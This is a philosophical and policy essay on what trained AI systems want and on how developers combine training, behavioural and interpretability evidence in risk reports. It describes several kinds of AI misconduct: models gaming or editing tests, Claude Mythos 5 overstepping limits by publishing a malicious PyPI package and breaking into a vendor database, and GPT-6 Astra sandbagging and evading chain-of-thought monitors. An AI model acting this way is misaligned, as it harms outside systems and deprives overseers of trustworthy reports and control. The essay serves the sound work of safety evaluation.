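*Teleosemantics* explains how an internal state can misrepresent things by borrowing the idea of a function from biology. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping is their function, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say it is failing. In the same way, if a state exists because it helped earlier creatures respond to cats, its function is to respond to cats, and something has gone wrong when paper triggers it. Many philosophers who hold this view count learning as a kind of selection too, so training could give functions to the states of a neural network.

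Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function when evolution or learning gives it control over some movement because it indicates that thing. Suppose one of B's features was active during training only when automatic tests would check B's program, and training therefore gave this feature control over whether B prints expected answers. On Dretske's account, the feature represents automatic tests, so if an ordinary data file activates it after release, B has misrepresented the file.

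Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at whatever uses it. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, but snapping fed its ancestors only when the thing was food, so Millikan concludes that the frog's visual state means there is food there. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains monkeys' calls in the same way, by how the monkeys that hear them respond. Karen Neander disagreed about the frog. She thinks the state represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious and so can't have been selected for detecting that.

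David Papineau applied the approach to desires. On his theory, a desire is for whatever effect it was selected for producing, so a desire for food is for food because such desires led our ancestors to get food. New desires are a problem for this theory. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. If someone now does, the desire has no history of selection, so it seems not to be a desire for anything. Papineau can answer that its component concepts, such as dancing and carrots, got their meaning from their role in older desires. He would need the same answer for an assistant that combined familiar concepts into a new goal.

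### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless said, in a passage Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, that Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he never knew them, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes. Teleosemantics leads to the same conclusion, though Davidson's reasons were different. On this theory, Swampman's brain states have no functions and are not about anything, because neither evolution nor learning selected them for anything. Swampman therefore has no desires, even though he is physically identical to Davidson, who did.

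A random number generator that happened to produce B's weights would create a Swampman, but copying B's weights to another machine would not, because the copy has those weights as a result of B's training.

Suppose two companies train copies of the same network on the same tasks, with the same random choices. One pays reviewers to check that each program works. The other uses automatic tests that would also accept programs that just print the expected answers. By luck, the network never tries this in either run, and each program gets the same score from both companies, so every update is the same and the two trained networks are identical. On a theory like Papineau's, the first network might still want to write working programs and the second might want to pass tests, because the first company rewarded programs for working and the second rewarded them for passing the tests.

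The theory may not give such a clear answer, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene that changes an antelope's hemoglobin so that the antelope takes up more oxygen, and can therefore reach higher ground with richer pasture. Evolution selected the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, B's programs passed the tests because they gave the right output, and they gave the right output because they worked. If B's desire is for the whole chain of effects, or for the part that both companies rewarded, the two networks may not differ much. Theories of this kind therefore need a rule for choosing one link in the chain. Without one, knowing how B was trained would not settle what B wants, even if its history is part of the answer.

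Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman wants nothing. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition with another coincidence, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The copy's "gas gauge" doesn't move as the amount of gas changes. Dretske says we have no basis for calling the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. Perhaps we would be equally wrong to say that Swampman wants something.

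Other defenders argue that intuitions can't settle the question. People in 1700 might have mistaken some other liquid for water if it looked and tasted the same, but it still wouldn't have been water. Similarly, Swampman's states might look like desires without being desires. They think we should first find the theory that best explains real creatures and then accept what it implies about imaginary ones.

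The objection is harder to answer if Swampman is conscious. It can then presumably seem to him that he is seeing something red, and this experience is apparently about something. Dretske accepted that Swampman would not be conscious. A critic of teleosemantics can't assume that an AI system is conscious, so the objection is weaker for the two companies' networks.

### Theories that look at the present

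Robert Cummins held that a part's function is what it contributes to the activity of the whole system. Swampman's heart moves blood around his body, so on this account it has the function of pumping even though it has no past. The two companies' networks would also have the same functions.

Interpretability researchers use a similar notion of function. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends studying trained networks as biologists study organisms, by finding out what each part does and how the parts work together. One of its examples is CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a label on it that reads "phone". This behavior became easy to explain once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

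The neurons behind CLIP's answer responded as they normally do, so their present causal role gives no reason to say that they malfunctioned. Critics consider this difficulty with malfunction the main weakness of Cummins's account. If a part's function is something it can actually do, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so it isn't malfunctioning. Some of Cummins's supporters reply that biology doesn't need the idea of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it does something statistically unusual. That second reply is less convincing for AI models, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If B had a serious flaw, all its copies would share it, so the flaw wouldn't be unusual among them.

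*Interpretationists* hold that a system's goals are whatever goals make the best sense of what it does and would do. In Daniel Dennett's version, we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we explain its behavior as an attempt to achieve something. Swampman would respond to everything as Davidson would, so an interpretationist has reason to attribute mostly the same goals to him. According to Chalmers, Davidson's own method for working out people's beliefs and desires used only facts about their behavior, yet Davidson denied that a replica who behaved exactly like him had any thoughts.

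Nicholas Shea's account combines present and historical facts. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire for a system only if the system uses it because of that information. Shea therefore requires a system to *exploit* the relation between its internal states and the world. He also requires a standard of success and failure that comes from the system's history, and he thinks learning alone can provide it, without evolution or a designer.

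If learning is enough to give a system's states content, a system with no past might soon acquire some. Once Swampman had learned to find Davidson's kitchen, some of his states could have the function of guiding him there. A random duplicate of B might never acquire content without further training, since its weights would stay fixed. But Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning a task from examples in a prompt as real learning, even though the weights don't change and the learning doesn't last. On that view, the duplicate's states could have functions for the length of a conversation.

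### Applying the theories to trained networks

Chalmers proposes building a *thought logger*, a system that lists another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. It would need a theory of which physical or computational facts give a state its content. Chalmers notes that most such theories are based on information (what a state correlates with), use (what it leads to), or both. He includes the network's history, along with its weights and activations, among the facts about a neural network that an interpreter could draw on.

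On some theories, the information a state carries depends on what that state correlated with while the system was learning. A thought logger built on such a theory would need the training record as well as the weights, and might produce different logs for two identical networks that were trained differently.

Chalmers also considers theories on which content depends on a system's surroundings. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that seems just like water but differs chemically. People there call it "water", so they mean something different by the word than we do, even if everything inside their heads is the same. One of Chalmers's solutions is to log only *narrow content*, which depends on nothing outside the system. For example, the logger could write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For Assistant A, it could write "wants approval from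 whoever checks this program" instead of naming the company's reviewers. Such a log would be the same for A and for a duplicate that had never encountered those reviewers, and it would give an evaluator most of what she needs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as more essential. They ask whether a language model's words and internal states can be about the world or only mean something to human readers. They don't see the model's lack of direct contact with the world as much of a problem. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others, and a model trained on human text likewise learns from others.

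Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model also needs a function that involves the world. Learning to predict the next word gives it only a standard for predicting words correctly. Many developers then train their models further on human ratings, and raters typically reward truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so when it says something false, it fails at that function and misrepresents the world. The model can have this function without being accurate most of the time. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. They argue that CLIP has no such function, because it learned only to match images with captions.

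If they are right, two chatbots with identical weights could differ in whether their false answers are misrepresentations, because only one of them learned from ratings for truthfulness. However, their argument is about descriptions of the world, not desires, which succeed when the world comes to match them. They leave open what standard of success goals might set for a model, and they take no position on whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model's connection to the world achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

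Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, are interested in what counts as an agent. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It slips on ice and goes the wrong way 25% of the time, and there is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Its chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

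0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

compared with 0.3 for choosing left. If the researchers made the cheese appear on the left 90% of the time and the mouse could learn this, it would start choosing left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change. They classify most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because these systems would adapt only if someone retrained them. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

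If the company told B that the tests now reject printed answers, B might start writing working programs without any retraining. By this definition, B would then seem to be an agent on its own, and so would an exact duplicate with no past. If B would change only after retraining, the agent is B together with its training process, and the duplicate would not be part of such an agent.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what reward corresponds to in people and animals. In a standard learning rule,

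new value = old value + (reward + value of what follows − old value)

If a mouse hears a sound it considers worthless and then gets cheese with a reward of 1, the sound's value rises from 0 to 1. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns from reward and also tries to maximize it. If people worked like this, they would value love and science only as ways to get reward signals, and the best life might be spent pressing a button that produced them.

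De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are instead evidence about a quantity he calls *basic value*, which the mind tries to maximize. Similarly, light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is, but we see the object, not the light. Other evidence can also change our estimates of basic value. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. Someone who knows that a reward signal is artificial can discount it, much as we can discount an optical illusion.

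Like Turner, de Font-Reaulx denies that an agent must aim at reward, but he is mainly describing natural minds. B may contain nothing like an estimate of basic value. If it does, the points it received for printing expected answers may have been misleading evidence about that value. De Font-Reaulx notes that such evidence can prevent an agent's estimates from ever becoming accurate. For example, an agent that aimed to eat healthily could keep misjudging which foods are healthy if its reward signal tracked sugar.

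On his account, basic value is whatever quantity controls motivation in proportion to its size. This depends on how a system works now, so two identical systems would be pursuing the same thing even if they had received different rewards. Their histories could still affect whether they had good evidence for their estimates.

### What a purely historical difference could change

Suppose each company gives its network a task that it can pass only by editing the tests, with the same instructions, tools and stored information. The networks are identical, so they are equally likely to edit the tests, whatever either of them really wants. On any of these theories, an evaluator who didn't understand the weights could still use the training as evidence about them.

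Using history to decide what a system wants can make forecasts of its behavior worse. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing red things there. The climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favors the kimu's ability to see red for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red things cause in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf. Similarly, a theory based on past rewards might imply that the CoinRun agent wanted coins, but the agent ran past them. Neander's theory does better with the kimu because it requires a creature's senses to respond to what its brain state represents.

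A purely historical difference could change which of a system's responses count as errors. Suppose B's "automatic test" feature is active for real tests and for some ordinary data files. Inspectors can find out what activates it and what B does next. If Dretske is right, they also need to know what training selected the feature for before they can say whether B mistakes the data files for tests or represents a broader category that includes both. The forecast of B's behavior is the same either way, as long as the inspectors report everything that activates the feature. If they report only that B "detects tests", the evaluator may not expect B to print answers when it finds a data file.

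The best argument for including history is that content needs a standard of correctness, and a list of present causes and effects doesn't provide one. Biologists already classify many things, including species, by their history. They also count a failing kidney as a kidney, even when it can no longer filter blood. Similarly, if a network has stopped doing what training selected it to do, it makes sense to say that it has failed by its own standard.

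The best reply is that a purely historical difference has no effect on what a system can cause, and science explains events by their causes. We can also judge B's work by a standard that doesn't come from B's past. If a user asks for a working program and gets printed answers instead, B has done the job badly, whether or not it has misrepresented anything. This reply seems strong enough for the evaluator, who wants to know what B will do and whether that would be acceptable. It is less convincing as an account of what thoughts and desires are, and someone who wanted to satisfy B's desires might need to settle what they are first.

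The term "proxy goal" also depends on history, since a goal counts as one only if pursuing it earned good scores in training. Imagine that B does aim to pass tests by whatever means, and that a random number generator produces a network with the same weights. That network has no proxy goal in this sense, since nobody trained it. It would still cheat as often as B in the same situations, and the evaluator should trust it no more than she trusts B.

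## How developers combine training evidence with internal evidence

Whatever B desires in the philosophers' sense, a company that releases an assistant has to judge what the assistant will do when nobody is checking. Anthropic publishes its judgments as numbered claims, so readers can see fairly easily how the company uses each kind of evidence.

### Anthropic's arguments about its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, starts with "prior expectations". These are based on experience with earlier models, what training gave the model an incentive to do, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing subtly misaligned models even on purpose. The next claim rests on an alignment assessment of the finished model, where Anthropic also argues that it had not spoiled its tests by optimizing against them.

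Anthropic uses the interpretability findings to support a further claim, that the model could not have undermined the assessment. It also supports this claim with experiments on model organisms and tests of whether the model can hide messages in its reasoning. So in this report, Anthropic bases its starting estimate on training, revises it using the assessment, and uses internal evidence mainly to help show that the assessment can be trusted.

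That indirect role can be very useful. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 models trained like B have a proxy goal, and that 120 of those recognize tests and behave well in them for that reason. Behavioral tests catch 252 of the other 280. If every model without a proxy goal passes, 148 of the 748 models that pass have one, or 20%. Now suppose inspectors can detect nine in ten of the 120 models that recognize tests. Removing the detected models leaves 640, of which 40, or 6%, have a proxy goal, even though the inspectors never looked for the goal itself.

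Anthropic said in February that it did not believe Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

By August the company had divided the argument more finely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month has four supporting claims about unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, meaning that it would affect the model's conduct generally:

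| Basis for the claim | Kind of evidence | How likely such misalignment is |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Comparison with similar models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Training experiments | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training these models had | Training origin | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Tests of the finished model | Unlikely |
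| All of these together | | Very unlikely |

All four verdicts agree, though they differ in strength, so no internal finding had to override an expectation drawn from training, or the reverse. Anthropic gets equal reassurance from assessing these models and from its experience with earlier ones, and less from the training these models actually had. Its experience with earlier models is also partly evidence about training, since those models are a good guide only if the company trained the new ones in a similar way.

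The combined strength of the four claims depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 25%, and that Anthropic reached each verdict starting from even odds. If the four bodies of evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 1 to 729 (9 × 3 × 3 × 9), or a 0.14% chance. If the first three all rested on the same facts about how such training tends to turn out, only the strongest of them should count. The odds would then be 1 to 81, or a 1.2% chance, which is nearly nine times as high.

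The "very unlikely" verdict also wouldn't cover an assistant that cheats only where there are automatic tests. Anthropic assesses context-dependent misalignment separately and claims only that its expected harm is low. The report lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. If B has a proxy goal, it is probably context-dependent.

In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research doubts that the assessment is that reliable, but adds that current assessments aren't critical, because models at Mythos Preview's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before any assessment. On that view, inspection is nearly redundant for now, since an evaluator who would release the model whatever the inspectors reported doesn't need their report.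 This stops being true once models are capable enough for a hidden goal to be disastrous.

### Explaining an incident after the fact

Anthropic had to use all three kinds of evidence after several of its models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a piece of secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment gave them access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security vendor's database.

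Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation. On July 30, Anthropic largely accepted what the models said and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of behavioral evidence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. They also showed individual signs, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the signs in whatever way let it continue, and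 that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

The internal evidence supported the same conclusion, but analyses of activations only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than it had. This evidence alone would hardly have justified rejecting the model's own account.

Anthropic then looked for a cause in training but did not find a definitive one. This kind of biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. It could still have come from an earlier stage of training and persisted because nothing removed it. An evaluator with only the reinforcement learning result might have expected Mythos 5 to reason soundly, but Anthropic did not treat the missing cause as a reason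 to doubt that the model had reasoned this way. Training evidence was more useful for finding a remedy. When researchers added more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a test they had kept out of training.

None of the evidence collected before release had indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. However, it had already reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes acted recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model knew these actions were transgressive as it took them.

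Despite that finding, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, the general-access version, as very low. But in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A rating can also carry over from one model to the next. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasoned partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, noting that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. If the first rating is too optimistic, the second may be too. In this case, the newer model did behave better in a simulated version of the exercise, where Opus 5 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic is cautious about what the simulation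 shows, because the models correctly said they were in one.

### OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions training mainly to explain why the model should be safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports new training against jailbreaks, and alignment improvements ranging from the choice of pre-training data to how it grades answers in reinforcement learning. The overview doesn't describe these changes in detail, so readers can't use them to work out which unintended goals Astra might have picked up.

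The evidence that Astra is better aligned is behavioral. It did better on a new suite of alignment tests, and it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the overview, OpenAI cites no findings from weights or activations.

OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought has become less useful to monitors. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

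This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret if the flags depended partly on written reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and monitors flagged 80 of them. If Astra got 40 flags and the monitors caught the same share of its misbehavior, it misbehaved in 50 tasks. If they caught only half, it misbehaved in 80, and most of the apparent improvement would come from its quieter reasoning. A model's reasoning also affected monitoring at Anthropic, where new monitors run on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

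OpenAI's main reply is that the evasion results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. This is fair evidence about ordinary use, but weaker evidence about a model that had its own reason to avoid notice. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. It does not name a method, but inspecting activations is an obvious candidate.

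An evaluator would also want to know whether OpenAI kept these alignment tests in reserve or graded Astra on something very similar in training.

### Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that internal evidence alone would make a company act. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), he argues that if a misaligned system has not yet done anything plainly bad, a finding from its internals alone would probably not convince people who were not already inclined to believe it.

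B shows why this is plausible. Suppose inspectors report that B has the goal of passing tests by any means, but nobody has ever seen it cheat. Withdrawing B would be expensive, and to agree to it, the company's executives would have to trust the inspection tool, which researchers have tested mostly on goals they planted themselves. The executives would need much less trust in anyone's methods if they had a transcript in which B edits the tests and reports success.

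Greenblatt's claim is about what will persuade people, so internal evidence could still be accurate. Inspectors could also use that evidence to choose which situations to try, and so obtain the transcript. Anthropic's ratings fit his view fairly well, since they rose after real break-ins but not after the earlier finding that Mythos 5 knew when it was transgressing. However, the break-ins were also much more serious than the conduct described in the earlier card, which could also explain the increase.

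Behavior can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic had complete transcripts of the PyPI attack in July and still took it for something close to an operational failure, and it reached a different view only after weeks of further experiments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a kind of brain scan for AI models that would be very likely to find problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers could scan a model, adjust its training, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. Amodei proposes using interpretability as a test set for alignment, like the data developers keep out of a model's training and use to evaluate it. Methods such as training on human ratings would serve as the training set. The scan would be valuable because training might have taught a model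 only to appear aligned.

Amodei's proposal gives training a much smaller role as evidence of a model's values, but it still requires some knowledge of training. A test set is useful only if nobody trained on it, so he warns developers to be very hesitant about optimizing a model on what interpretability tools detect. Anyone who relies on the scan needs to know whether the developers followed that advice.

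The two positions conflict most directly when a scan finds a dangerous goal in a model that has behaved perfectly. Amodei's scan would be most useful in this case, but Greenblatt expects that it would fail to persuade. A record of correct predictions, which would itself be behavioral evidence, could bring the two positions closer. If inspectors had predicted from internals alone how 20 models would misbehave in new situations, and 19 then misbehaved as predicted, executives would have a much better reason to accept the twenty-first prediction.

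### Evaluators with only part of the evidence

Outside evaluators rarely have everything. Suppose one evaluator has only the training records of A and B, and another has only their weights and the tool that errs 10% of the time. The second doesn't know which assistant had which training, and considers careful and gameable training equally likely for each. With the earlier starting figures of 5% and 40%, they would reach these estimates of the chance of a proxy goal after the tool had cleared both assistants:

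| What the evaluator has | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Training record only | 5% | 40% |
| Weights and a clean reading only | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Both | 0.6% | 6.9% |

An evaluator with only the weights can't tell the assistants apart, so she trusts A too little and B too much. She puts the odds that each has a proxy goal at 1 to 31. If a proxy goal would do 15 times as much harm as an unsupervised sound assistant does good, she would leave both unsupervised. If she also had the record, she would put B's odds at 1 to 13.5 and supervise it. An evaluator with only the record would make the right decision about both assistants here. But she would still leave A unsupervised if the tool had flagged it, because she wouldn't know about the flag, and A would then have a 32% chance of having a proxy goal.

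The table doesn't show everything each evaluator could do. An evaluator with the weights can run the assistants on any task, alter their activations, and look for traces of their training, but she can't count on finding out whether the company trained them against her tool. An evaluator with a full record can check the reward code for loopholes and might train similar models to see what goals they acquire, but she has to trust that the record describes the model the company sells.

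METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and the risks they pose, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments with differing amounts of access. Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and they changed no conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument follows from its evidence, but they can't check the evidence against the weights or the training record.

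METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

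People outside AI companies depend on what the companies choose to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal in August that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He found Anthropic's report mildly reassuring overall, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst.

### What European law asks about training

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this information by law. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers its training methods, its key design choices and the reasons for them, and where the data came from. The documentation must also state what the model is designed to optimize for. If a model is powerful enough to be classed as posing systemic risk, the provider must add the model's evaluation results and describe adaptations such as alignment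 training and fine-tuning. These provisions do not expressly require inspecting the model's internals.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its safety practices align with the Act's code of practice for such models and with California's law on frontier AI. Providers must give the full documentation to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities on request, but the documentation duty does not require them to publish it. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter list, which covers the training data but not what the model is designed to optimize for.

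The Act also exempts providers from both documentation duties if they release a model's weights under a free and open-source license, unless the model poses systemic risk. An evaluator can download such a model and inspect it as closely as her tools allow, but she may have no record of how it was trained.

Even a regulator with the full documentation might not learn that B's tests could be gamed. "Designed to optimize for" most naturally describes what the developers intended, so the regulator would learn of the flaw only if the account of the training methods was detailed enough to include it.
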